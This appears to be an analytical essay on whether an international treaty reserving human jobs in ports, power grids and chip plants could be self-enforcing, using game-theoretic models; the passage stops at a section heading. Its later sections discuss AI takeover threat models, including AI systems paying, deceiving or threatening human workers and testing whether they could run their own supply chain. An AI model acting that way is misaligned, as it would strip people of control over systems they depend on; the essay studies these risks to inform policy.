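# Could a treaty limiting the automation of critical infrastructure enforce itself?

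## Automation limits and treaties without an enforcer

An automation limit is a state's commitment to keep people in specified jobs in its critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure stops a society working, such as electricity, water, ports, telecommunications and the supply of chips. The specified jobs are called human posts, which are jobs that the system cannot run without and that a rule reserves for a person. The hope is that AI systems will find it hard to do without humans if they need human workers to keep the power on. A single state could adopt a limit by law, but if its rivals automate, it pays higher costs and may get little safety in return, so the idea soon leads to a treaty. No world government can make states keep treaties, so this one would last only if it were self-enforcing, which means that no member would gain by leaving it or breaking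 it.

### A hypothetical treaty

Suppose a group of states signs a treaty that requires each party to publish a list of posts and fill them with people. The list covers the crews who repair high-voltage lines, the controllers who restart the grid after a blackout, port crane operators, harbour pilots, operators of water treatment works, technicians who splice telecommunications cables, and engineers who service the machines that print circuits on silicon chips. Each party also promises to install nothing that could do the work without these people. Inspectors from the other parties may visit, and a party may withdraw after a few months' notice. The parties may automate all other work as much as they like.

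The treaty would not limit how anyone trains an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a separate draft agreement that would restrict training so that no one builds AI far more capable than humans, and a state could sign both.

Drawing up the list is complicated. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that some tasks, such as balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, are too fast for any human. The treaty would have to leave those tasks to machines. They also distinguish a supervisor who can interrupt an autonomous system from a person who must approve its actions beforehand. The supervisor does not hold a human post, because the plant keeps running when the supervisor is away. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI in infrastructure, but it does not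 forbid fully automated operation.

The argument for the treaty is that AI systems run on chips and electricity that people still have to produce and maintain, so they have a reason not to get rid of people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes the point at which this dependence would end, when a population of AI systems with its own robots and factories could keep copying itself even if every human died. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats AI's dependence on what humans supply as a source of human leverage, and assumes that it fades as AI grows more capable. An automation limit would keep AI dependent on people even after the technology no longer required it. It is less clear whether that would prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take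 over and stay in control while people still did key physical work for them.

Related proposals are also hard to sustain if other countries don't adopt them. Bill Gates has suggested "Human Reserved" jobs, such as childcare and jury service, mostly out of concern for employment. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) asks how a country could protect such jobs if foreign competitors automate them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that if only some countries restrict AI's influence, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI wanted to ban robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need human maintenance, and concluded that the ban would have to be global and violations easy to spot.

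### Why a treaty is not a contract

A court can take money from a firm that breaks a contract, but this mostly fails between states. A chapter on environmental agreements from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, explains that an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the accused state to defend itself there or to accept the punishment if it loses. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, the two states whose AI matters most, can each veto them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would keep such an agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations.

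States may also stay out of a treaty, and they can usually leave one, though the law sets conditions. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, as Finke sets it out, a party may withdraw if the treaty provides for it or if all the other parties consent. Without either, it may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Many treaties do have a withdrawal clause, usually with a notice period. For an agreement on AI training, Finke recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. For a treaty on human posts, the equivalent notice period would be the time a departing state needs to automate its ports and power stations. A withdrawal can succeed even if other states think it unlawful. North Korea has nuclear weapons, although the United Nations does not accept its exit from the nuclear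 Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

A treaty can fail on participation, if states don't join or don't stay in, or on compliance, if members don't do what they promised. A state that never signs and automates everything has broken no promise. If a state signs and keeps its crane operators on the payroll but quietly installs software that can run the cranes without them, it is participating but not complying.

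The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that participation in a treaty is harder to secure than compliance. The largest breach that matters is a member acting exactly as it would outside the treaty. If the other members can credibly punish a state for staying out, they can also punish that breach, and smaller breaches need only smaller punishments, which are easier to carry out. If they cannot deter a state from leaving, it can give notice and withdraw, so compliance never becomes an issue. The argument depends on the other members noticing the cheating, though, and software in a port's control room is easy to miss.

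States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars conclude that enforcement hardly matters. Barrett suggests another explanation, that states may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway. Every government could sign an automation treaty if it listed only posts that nobody planned to automate. Members would then continue to free-ride, enjoying the safety that other states' restraint provides while automating their own infrastructure, and all of them would do too little.

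### What "self-enforcing" means

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, gives the usual definition, which comes from a model in three stages. Each state decides on its own whether to join. The members then choose their actions together, so as to get the best total result for themselves. Finally each outsider does whatever suits it best. The treaty is self-enforcing if nobody wants to revise any of these decisions. For the automation treaty that comes to the following:

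- Given the treaty and its membership, no outsider wants to change how much it automates.
- Given who has joined, the members acting jointly do not want to change the list of human posts.
- Given what every other state has decided about joining, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to come in.

Economists split the last condition into internal stability (no member does better by leaving) and external stability (no outsider does better by joining). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) uses these terms. A set of members that passes both tests is a stable coalition.

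The condition on members acting jointly matters because it rules out bluffs. Members might threaten to automate everything if any state leaves. But once a state has left, the rest will do whatever is then best for them as a group, which may well be to keep most of their posts filled. A state thinking of leaving can work this out in advance.

Barrett's model also assumes compliance. States are free to join a treaty or not, but the model relies on the customary principle that a treaty binds those that join. Members of a treaty that met all three conditions could therefore still automate in secret, so compliance needs a separate argument.

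### Two states, three games

This analysis uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case has two states, A and B. Each either restrains itself, by keeping its human posts filled, or automates them. Each state therefore has four possible outcomes: both restrain, both automate, it automates alone, or it restrains alone. A state's payoff is how much it values an outcome, and for now only the ranking matters. The tables below rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. The examples are invented.

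Take ports. An automated port is cheaper to run and draws ships away from a staffed one. Suppose that each automated port adds a little to a danger of AI takeover that both states share. The addition is less than the automating state saves, but two automated ports together cost each state more than it saves. This is a prisoners' dilemma:

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
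| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by restraining. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by restraining. A therefore automates regardless of what B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. Mutual automation is the game's only Nash equilibrium. FAO works through the same game for pollution and adds a penalty of 2 for the state that does not cooperate. If the ranks above are treated as amounts of money, the penalty has the same effect here. When the other state restrains, automating brings 2 and restraint brings 3. When the other state automates, automating brings 0 and restraint brings 1. Both states would therefore restrain, but nobody can collect the penalty.

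Chip plants could produce an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Suppose that a fully automated chip industry in either state would be enough for AI systems to do without people, and that both governments fear this more than they value the savings:

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to limit automation if B does. If B automates, A faces the danger anyway, and keeping its own plants staffed only adds expense. Joint restraint and joint automation are both Nash equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This makes it much easier for a treaty to work, since it only has to make each state confident that the other will limit automation, and no one needs to collect a penalty.

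Change one fact about the chip plants and the game becomes chicken. Suppose that AI systems need what both states make, because one builds the chip-making machines and the other makes the chips. People in either country's plants are then enough to keep the AI systems dependent, and one state's restraint protects both:

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
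| **A automates** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each state would prefer that only the other limit its automation, but would limit its own rather than see both automate. The table has two Nash equilibria, and in each, one state limits its automation and the other free-rides. A treaty in this case would have to settle which state limits its automation. If it asked both to do so, each would be tempted to automate and rely on the other's restraint.

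Payoff tables for two states are a poor guide to a world of about 190 countries. Barrett sees a huge difference even between two players and three, and notes that real choices are rarely all or nothing. For example, a state can automate its ports but keep people running its power stations.

### A theory made for pollution

Economists developed the theory of self-enforcing treaties to study shared environmental resources. The founding paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), assumes that no third party can enforce an agreement. It finds, in two different models, that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

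FAO's chapter sets out the basic model. Country *i* cuts its pollution by qᵢ, all countries together cut theirs by Q, and the country's net benefit is

wQ − cqᵢ²/2

where w is what each country gains from one unit of cuts made anywhere and c governs how quickly the cost of its own cuts rises. A country acting for itself cuts until the last unit costs as much as that country gains from it, which happens at w/c. If all N countries act together, each counts the gain to everyone and cuts N times as much. With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, each cuts 40 units when acting alone and 400 when they cooperate, and the net benefit per country rises from 3,800 to 20,000. Replace pollution cuts with human posts kept and the basic problem is still there: the state that keeps the posts bears the cost, and the safety goes to everybody.

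Barrett suggests applying the 2013 model to space debris and antibiotic resistance, but nobody seems to have published an application to limits on automation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest. It describes a scenario in which governments agree to slow automation and the agreements fail as a prisoners' dilemma, because any country that cheats captures the market, but it doesn't model which countries would join. Other papers have models but cover different subjects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses two states that either race to superintelligence or pause, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models participation and compliance in an agreement on AI restraint. The results on pollution treaties are published economics, but extending them to automation treaties is inference and deserves less confidence.

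The inference could be wrong because AI takeover differs from the pollution in the basic model in two ways. In the model, every country knows w, which is the same for all of them. Governments disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, and even whether it is possible, so one that puts the danger near zero would see different payoffs from a neighbour that takes it seriously. The model also assumes that damage grows steadily, with each extra unit of pollution doing a bit more harm. Automation might do no harm of this kind for years and then a great deal at once, when AI systems no longer need the people who are left.

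The harm might also be permanent, which would limit when states could punish a defector. One of Barrett's two 1994 models is a repeated game, in which countries can punish a defection in later rounds. For example, a state that pollutes too much in one decade can face retaliation in the next. After an AI takeover there might be no later round, so states would have to punish a defector while it was still automating.

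## What a state gains and risks by automating its infrastructure

Ranking the outcomes is enough to tell a prisoners' dilemma from chicken. To work out what ten or a hundred states would do, one needs amounts as well:

- The efficiency gain (g) is what a state gains from automating even if every other state automates too. A power company's smaller wage bill belongs here.
- The rivalry gain (r) is what a state gains by automating when its rivals do not, for example because ships move to its cheaper port. The rivals lose the same amount.
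- The expected harm (H) is the added loss that each state expects from AI takeover if all states automate. It equals the added probability of a takeover multiplied by the damage.

### The payoff of one state

The simplest payoff function that combines the three amounts is a new construction, not a published result:

payoff = g·a + r·(a − m) − H·R

The state's own choice, a, runs from 0 if it keeps all its human posts filled to 1 if it automates them all. The average choice of the other states is m. R is the share of the full takeover risk that the world has reached, from 0 when no state has automated to 1 when every state has. How R rises as more states automate determines which of the three games they are playing.

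Suppose there are ten identical states, with g = 1, r = 1 and H = 4. These numbers are not estimates of anything. The payoffs are then:

| Who automates | A state that automates gets | A state that keeps its posts gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| One state | 2 − 4R | −1/9 − 4R |
| All ten | 1 − 4 = −3 | – |

When only one of the ten states automates, it gains 1 from efficiency and 1 from rivalry. For each of the other nine, one rival out of nine has automated, so m is 1/9 and the state loses 1/9. Together the nine lose the 1 that the automating state gained from rivalry. The rivalry terms sum to zero however many states automate, because each state that automates adds r to its own payoff and takes r/9 from each of the nine others, so r can't make the world as a whole richer.

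Each state still wants to automate. Switching from human posts to automation raises a state's payoff by g + r = 2, whatever the others do, minus the harm the switch does to that state. At H = 4, the state gains overall if its switch adds less than half of the full takeover risk. The ten states together gain only g = 1 from the switch, and all ten suffer the harm, so the group is worse off if the switch adds more than a fortieth of the full risk. Between a fortieth and a half, a state will automate even though the group loses. Without the rivalry gain r, the upper limit would be a quarter.

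Under the function, each state gets g − H if everyone automates and 0 if nobody does. A treaty that keeps every post filled is therefore better than full automation only if H is larger than g.

### What automation saves

Container ports are a good place to look for g, because operators have been automating them since the early 1990s, but the savings so far are unimpressive. Automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to a 2021 report by the OECD's International Transport Forum, summarised in Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Automation reduced labour costs, but the machines cost more than the ones they replaced, so whether a container became cheaper to handle depended on local wages and how many workers the machines displaced.

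In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed more than 40 port executives, equipment suppliers and other experts. It found that operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15 to 35%, but productivity had also fallen, by 7 to 15%. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal needs operating costs 25% below a conventional one's to justify the investment, and concluded that results like these couldn't make up for the initial expense. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports a later survey of terminal managers, who had slightly underestimated how much they would save on labour but overestimated how far the cost per container would fall.

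The US Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, could find no usable data on the effects of port automation. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) therefore relies on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators and others in the industry. Most of them said that automation can increase a terminal's capacity. But two operators said that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, which they had not expected. A few American ports and operators thought that automated cranes and vehicles could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for themselves, by which time the equipment is near the end of its life.

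*The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) compared 20 ports around the Mediterranean and found that the more automated ones were, if anything, slightly less efficient. This is weak evidence, because the automation index also gives ports credit for things like joining innovation projects, and Tsagkaris and Moschovou note that their method finds associations, not causes.

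Newer terminals may do better. The company that runs Shanghai's Yangshan terminal says its control system has raised loading efficiency and yard capacity by about 30% compared with traditional operations, and that a single crane has peaked at more than 60 container moves an hour, according to the state-run People's Daily Online (*How Shanghai powers the world's fastest port operations?*, 2026). But in a survey of 103 industry experts reported by Bylett (*AI commercial returns questioned…*, 2026), 41% named uncertain returns as the biggest obstacle to using more AI. Bylett also reports a Chinese government claim that an AI logistics platform at the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan has cut average transport costs by 6.7%.

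Operators' choices are probably better evidence than their statements. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automation, about 9% of the world's main container terminals. If automation were very profitable everywhere, that share should be higher after thirty years, although unions have also held it back.

None of this evidence quite covers the automation that a treaty would forbid. The treaty would reserve for people only the jobs that a port can't run without, and even at Yangshan people still control the cranes with joysticks. A port could therefore comply and still keep most of the savings measured so far.

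Labour costs give a rough upper limit on the savings from automating electricity and water. American utilities spent $104.9 billion on their workers in 2024 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Compensation for Utilities*, 2025), about 14% of the $733.0 billion their output was worth (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Sectoral Output for Utilities*, 2025). These figures cover all utilities, including gas, so the share for electricity or water alone could be higher or lower. A utility that replaced all its workers with robots that cost nothing would save that 14%. If human posts made up a fifth of the payroll, keeping them would cost less than 3% of output.

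A state may automate its infrastructure because it lacks workers, as well as to save on wages. One industry representative told GAO that some European countries regard port automation as a necessity because they are short of workers. If the law requires a person to do a job that nobody wants, a port or power station could sit idle. Automation doesn't always solve this problem, because it also creates jobs that are hard to fill. McKinsey's respondents with experience of automation named the shortage of specialised technical staff as their top problem, and said that even experienced engineers can take five years to train.

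The gain may be largest in chip manufacturing. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about its size in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk. Lee doubts that a chip plant would run dramatically faster without people. If he is right, automating a plant would save a few thousand salaries. Cotra thinks the financial gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, pointed out that the United States lacks people trained to staff new plants. If Cotra is right, limiting automation in this industry would cost a state much more than the savings on wages.

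The size of g will also change as machines improve. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, proposes some milestones. Today, removing all the people from any major sector would cut its output by 100%. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce some output without people, however poor, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Before adequacy, an automation limit sacrifices little output, since every sector needs people anyway. After supremacy, every human post reduces output. The treaty would thus be easiest to keep in the years before anyone needed it, and its members would be more and more tempted to leave as machines improved.

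### Accidents

Injuries and breakdowns also count toward g. Keeping people in these posts costs the state more than their wages if automation would prevent accidents, and less if the people prevent breakdowns.

Dock work is dangerous, and operators, who have a stake in the question, mostly say that automation makes it safer. One told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, and had had none in the months since it installed automated cranes. That is one terminal over a short period. Hansa reports that the International Transport Forum found little robust evidence of an overall improvement. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a federation of unions that also has a stake, says that three dockworkers died and many others were injured in New Zealand after automation increased the pressure of work.

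People are also useful when something unexpected happens. A few of GAO's interviewees said that rain or fog can blind an automated crane's sensors when a driver in the cab could still see, and that automated equipment needs human help in situations it wasn't programmed for. A few also said that connecting more equipment to the internet gives attackers more targets, though others thought their existing systems were just as exposed.

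Remote control keeps a person operating the crane and makes them safer than a driver in the cab of a manual crane, but also easier to replace. According to People's Daily Online, some of Yangshan's crane operators now work in downtown Shanghai, more than 100 kilometres from the ships. Software can send commands over the same network that the operators use. Once AI systems are good enough to do the operators' job, nobody has to build or install anything at the port to replace them.

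### Which sectors compete across borders

The size of r depends on whether customers can switch to a supplier abroad. A household in Lyon can't get its water from a more automated Spanish waterworks, so r for water is close to zero. Electricity is similar for households, although cheap power may attract factories and data centres from other countries. Chips can be shipped anywhere, so a manufacturer that falls behind can lose customers all over the world.

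Ports lie in between, and for many of them r is smaller than talk of a race suggests. An article in The Diplomat (2025) argues that the United States will become less competitive, especially against China, if it fails to automate its ports, but goods bound for Ohio can't be unloaded in Shanghai. S&P Global (2024) observes that American ports rarely compete with foreign ones, and names Seattle and Tacoma, which compete with Vancouver, as the exception. It adds that hardly any shipper would choose the most automated terminal in Los Angeles just because it is automated.

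Hubs where containers move from one ship to another risk losing more traffic, because the ships can call somewhere else. Singapore is such a hub, and its port officials told GAO that this was a key consideration in their decision to automate. In the first half of 2026, Ningbo-Zhoushan overtook Singapore as the world's second-busiest port, handling 22.9 million standard containers to Singapore's 22.74 million. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How China’s top 2 container ports became the world’s busiest* quotes an analyst who credits this partly to automation. It is unknown how much of Ningbo-Zhoushan's traffic would otherwise have gone to Singapore.

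Separating g from r is hard even within one country. APM Research Lab describes two studies of the automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Port employers paid for one, which found that the terminals handled more cargo and processed containers twice as fast. A union paid for the other, which attributed the extra cargo to larger terminals and to business diverted from neighbouring ones. Diverted cargo is a gain for one terminal and a loss for another, and if the two terminals were in different countries, the diversion would count as r.

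But some of what governments call competitiveness is really g. Tsagkaris and Moschovou cite a World Bank study estimating that more efficient ports could cut average shipping costs by up to 14% and raise exports by up to 2.2%. Cheaper shipping helps the country that buys the goods as well as the one that sells them.

In the ten-state example, setting r to zero halves what a state gains by automating, from 2 to 1. An automation limit should therefore be easier to sustain in water and electricity than in chip manufacturing. That is fairly good news for the treaty, because AI systems need electricity constantly but new chips only every few years.

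### The argument that human posts lower H

H counts only the harm that human posts would prevent. Suppose an AI takeover would do a state 100 units of harm, and its probability is 10% if every state automates and 6% if every state keeps its posts filled. H is then 4, the difference of four percentage points multiplied by 100. H excludes the remaining 6% risk because the treaty would not prevent it.

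The case for thinking that there is such a difference goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems need electricity, repairs and new chips.
2. People supply these things, and AI systems could not quickly replace them.
3. A takeover that killed these people, or lost their cooperation, would therefore end with the AI systems shutting down.
4. AI systems that were able to attempt a takeover would foresee this and hold back, or else they would try and fail.
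5. Automation limits would keep people indispensable even after robots could do the work.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes most of this argument in reply to the fear that a powerful AI might kill everyone at once without warning. It concludes that an AI that killed all humans would also destroy itself. Data centres depend on a power grid with many parts that break and need replacing. Their processors last about five to seven years, and each step in the supply chain for new ones relies on a few key firms scattered around the world. Much of those firms' expertise is unwritten and known only to their engineers.

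Lee makes a similar point in an exchange with Cotra in Asterisk. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the plants running again. Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, or that the systems may be intelligent enough to learn from the textbooks and by trial and error. She still guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

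AI systems are less certain to hold back. AI Impacts admits that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, which it must survive to achieve. A system without such goals might have no reason to keep the power on. A system might also overestimate what it can do, kill the people it needed and then break down. In that case the human posts would have failed to deter it, even though the reasoning behind them was correct.

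Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI gives some support to the claim that a rule could keep people indispensable. It requires robots and factories that already exist, so AI systems could have all the necessary skills and still not meet it. If people kept building and repairing the power plants and then all died, the AI systems might struggle to build robots in time, though she allows that they might find a creative solution. But she expects the AI industry's chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. An automation treaty would need to last much longer than that to be worthwhile.

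### How long people will be needed anyway

The treaty's value depends on how soon AI systems could do without people if nobody stopped them. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee estimates a less than 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

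Much of the disagreement in Cotra and Lee's exchange is about robots. Cotra said that manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these were more likely held back by their intelligence than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use to a business. He expects the move from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable machines to take 10 to 20 years. As an example, he cites sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well when he wrote about them six years earlier and still aren't everywhere.

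Lee also expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. The Yangshan terminal in 2026 fits that description fairly well. People's Daily Online reports that 155 driverless vehicles move containers there, and one logistics company had put 89 smart trucks on the road by the end of 2025. People still steer the cranes. The operator plans to add robots that undo the locks holding containers together, which is the kind of small, fiddly task Lee has in mind.

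Cotra said she would want a graph of how fast robotic hands are improving, and a survey of how many people each step in making chips and electricity still requires. A treaty secretariat would want the same survey, since it would show which posts are worth reserving for people. If Lee is right, people will keep most of these posts for decades with or without a treaty. States would then give up little by signing one, and it would achieve little for a long time. If Cotra is right, states have perhaps ten years to agree on a treaty.

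### Could AI systems get round the human posts?

An AI that needs workers could pay, deceive or threaten them, so it doesn't necessarily need their consent. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to win over all the relevant people, who live in many countries and hold different views, and that this is much harder than persuading a small group it has chosen. This is a good reply to the concern that an AI could threaten workers, but a weaker one to the concern that it could pay them. Someone who repairs power lines does it because the utility pays, and would probably carry on if AI systems had quietly taken control of the utility. Workers who found out could strike, but a strike that cut off power to the data centres might also cut it off to hospitals and homes.

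The number of posts reserved for people matters a great deal. Cotra worries about the point at which AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, because a few willing helpers or hostages would then be enough. When she asked Lee about AI systems directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, he thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't tolerate it. An automation limit would therefore do more good if it reserved many posts in many countries, and if those posts required skills that an AI could not supply through an earpiece.

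People might also hand over control without any takeover. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a future in which each AI system does what its user wants, and people voluntarily give these systems more and more power until the systems control most of the world's resources. A treaty requiring human crane drivers and grid engineers would not stop a company or a ministry from leaving all its decisions to AI. It might make it easier for people to take back control, since they would still be running the power stations. But they would have to want to, and they would have to act together against the advice of systems they had come to rely on. Keeping people in these jobs probably reduces this danger less than it reduces the danger of a violent takeover.

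AI systems might also need much less than today's economy. Cotra suggests that they could at first make do with existing hardware by running smaller, more efficient versions of themselves. She also takes seriously the idea that very intelligent systems could skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee believes these machines would take decades to develop. He also thinks a small base of conventional industry would not work, because a modern economy has too many scattered tasks, such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable.

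A small base would also be risky for the AI to rely on without a trial run. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain, and that people could spot it making chips or maintaining its own grid far more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. An automation treaty would strengthen this point, but only in countries that have joined, because a chip plant without people would itself be a violation and inspectors would not need to guess its purpose. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it does not consider the problem from the AI's side, and so overstates the obstacles by missing obvious ways to lessen them. The objection seems fair, since a system much more intelligent than its critics might well find a route that none of them has listed.

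These objections lower H, but they don't make a takeover less harmful. In the earlier example, a takeover means a loss of 100 for each state and has a probability of 10% if everyone automates. If AI systems could bypass the human posts so easily that the posts lowered the probability only to 9.5%, H would be 0.5. That is less than the efficiency gain of 1, so all ten states would do better to automate everything and look for safety elsewhere. The treaty would be worth signing only if the posts lowered the probability to below 9%.

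## Prisoners' dilemma, assurance game or chicken

The payoff function does not specify how the risk share R rises as more states automate, and each of three possible patterns produces a different game. R could rise a little with each state, jump to its maximum as soon as one state automates, or stay at zero until the last one does.

### The test

Take a state that is deciding whether to automate when the other nine have already made their choices. It gains g + r whatever they chose, because a state that automates late wins back the business it was losing. The cost is H times the share of the full risk that its own automation adds. The state therefore automates if

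g + r > H × (extra share of the risk)

The right-hand side leaves out the harm to the other nine states. It also leaves out the risk others have already created, since the state can't remove that risk by keeping its own posts.

The standard economic model of shared goods adds up everyone's contributions. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) credits Jack Hirshleifer with extending the model to two other rules in 1983. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe all the islanders are. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines the amount, as when one research team makes a breakthrough that everybody can use.

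In the automation treaty, the shared good is safety from AI takeover, and a state contributes by keeping its human posts. Under the weakest-link rule, one automated state is enough to bring the full risk, while under the best-shot rule one state that keeps its posts is enough to prevent it. The table shows how much harm the next state to automate would do to itself in the ten-state example, where g = 1, r = 1 and H = 4. That state automates wherever the harm is below 2.

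| States that have already automated | Equal steps | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| One to eight | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |

### If risk grows in equal steps

When each state adds a tenth of the full risk, a state that automates gains 2 and loses 0.4, so it is 1.6 better off whatever the others do. All ten therefore automate, and each gets −3. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each would be 3 better off if all refrained.

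The problem gets worse as the number of states grows, because each is responsible for a smaller share of the risk. With N identical states, the game is a prisoners' dilemma whenever H is between g and N × (g + r). In the example, that range is 1 to 20 for ten states and 1 to 200 for a hundred.

Risk would grow in roughly this way if every automated country gave AI systems a separate chance to take over. If each country added an independent risk of 0.4%, ten would add about 3.9% in total, and the tenth would add almost as much as the first.

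The chances are probably not independent, though. If the same few AI models run power stations in all ten countries, a dangerous flaw in one model will be present in all of them, so most of the risk may come from the first country to hand over its infrastructure.

Countries also differ in size. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, point out that the United States produced 18% of the world's carbon dioxide from energy in 2009 and China 25%, so a model that treats every country as a minor contributor doesn't fit. Todd Sandler's slides for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (2023) include a weighted sum among eight possible rules. With unequal weights, a state that expected its own automation to add more than half of the full risk would refrain at H = 4 without any treaty. Perhaps the United States or China could be in that position, but hardly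 any other state.

### If one automated state is enough

Now suppose the weakest-link rule holds. The first state to automate gains 2 but does itself 4 of harm, so no state wants to go first. Once one has, the full risk is there, so every other state gains 2 by following. Either no state automates and each gets 0, or all states do and each gets −3. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so this is an assurance game.

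The bad equilibrium, in which all ten states have automated, is hard to leave. A state that brings its people back alone loses 2 and doesn't reduce the risk. Even nine states returning together wouldn't reduce it without the tenth. But a state that automates alone by mistake gets −2 and can return to 0 by reversing course before anyone follows.

Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) named the assurance problem and contrasted it with an "isolation paradox", a prisoners' dilemma with many players. Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) models both with so many players that each is negligible. In that version of the assurance problem, the payoff from cooperating has to jump when cooperation becomes unanimous. The weakest-link rule contains a similar jump, since a group of ten states gets no safety if nine show restraint and full safety if all ten do.

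That is a strong assumption, and it needs an explanation of how AI would spread from one automated country to the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) provides the economic part. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more of them, which raises output again, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. A country with an early lead pulls further ahead and may end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* adds that if this happened fast, the leader could also quickly gain a decisive military advantage. Both essays are about the power of countries, but AI systems that seized control of the leading country would presumably gain its advantage.

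Forethought also gives reasons why this might not happen. The other countries can trade with each other, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them all, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could plausibly raise that share above a half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. It considers copying a more serious obstacle, because countries that are behind can adopt technologies the leader worked hard to invent. It concludes that the leader would have to make a concerted effort to stop them.

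An automation treaty would weaken this obstacle. Its members would have promised not to install the machines they could copy, so they would fall behind unless they abandoned the treaty. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* also argues that leaks would become much rarer once no human knew the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everybody else, unless they attacked it or cut off most of its trade.

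If other states could do that in time, one automated state would not create the full risk. It is also hard to believe that even a very small country could create that risk by automating its ports and waterworks. The weakest-link rule is more plausible for a country that already leads in AI and makes much of its own hardware.

Cooperation between unequal states can fail even if the rule holds. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, find that identical players don't need to coordinate their policies, but that cooperation between unequal players fails unless some pay others. For example, suppose nine of the ten states have H = 4 and the tenth has H = 1.5. The tenth gains 0.5 by automating first. The other nine then follow, and each ends up 3 worse off than under joint restraint. The nine could prevent this by each paying the tenth about 0.06,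 a little over 0.5 in total. But DeCanio and Fremstad warn that such payments in general give every state a reason to announce that it is about to defect.

### If one human-run state is enough

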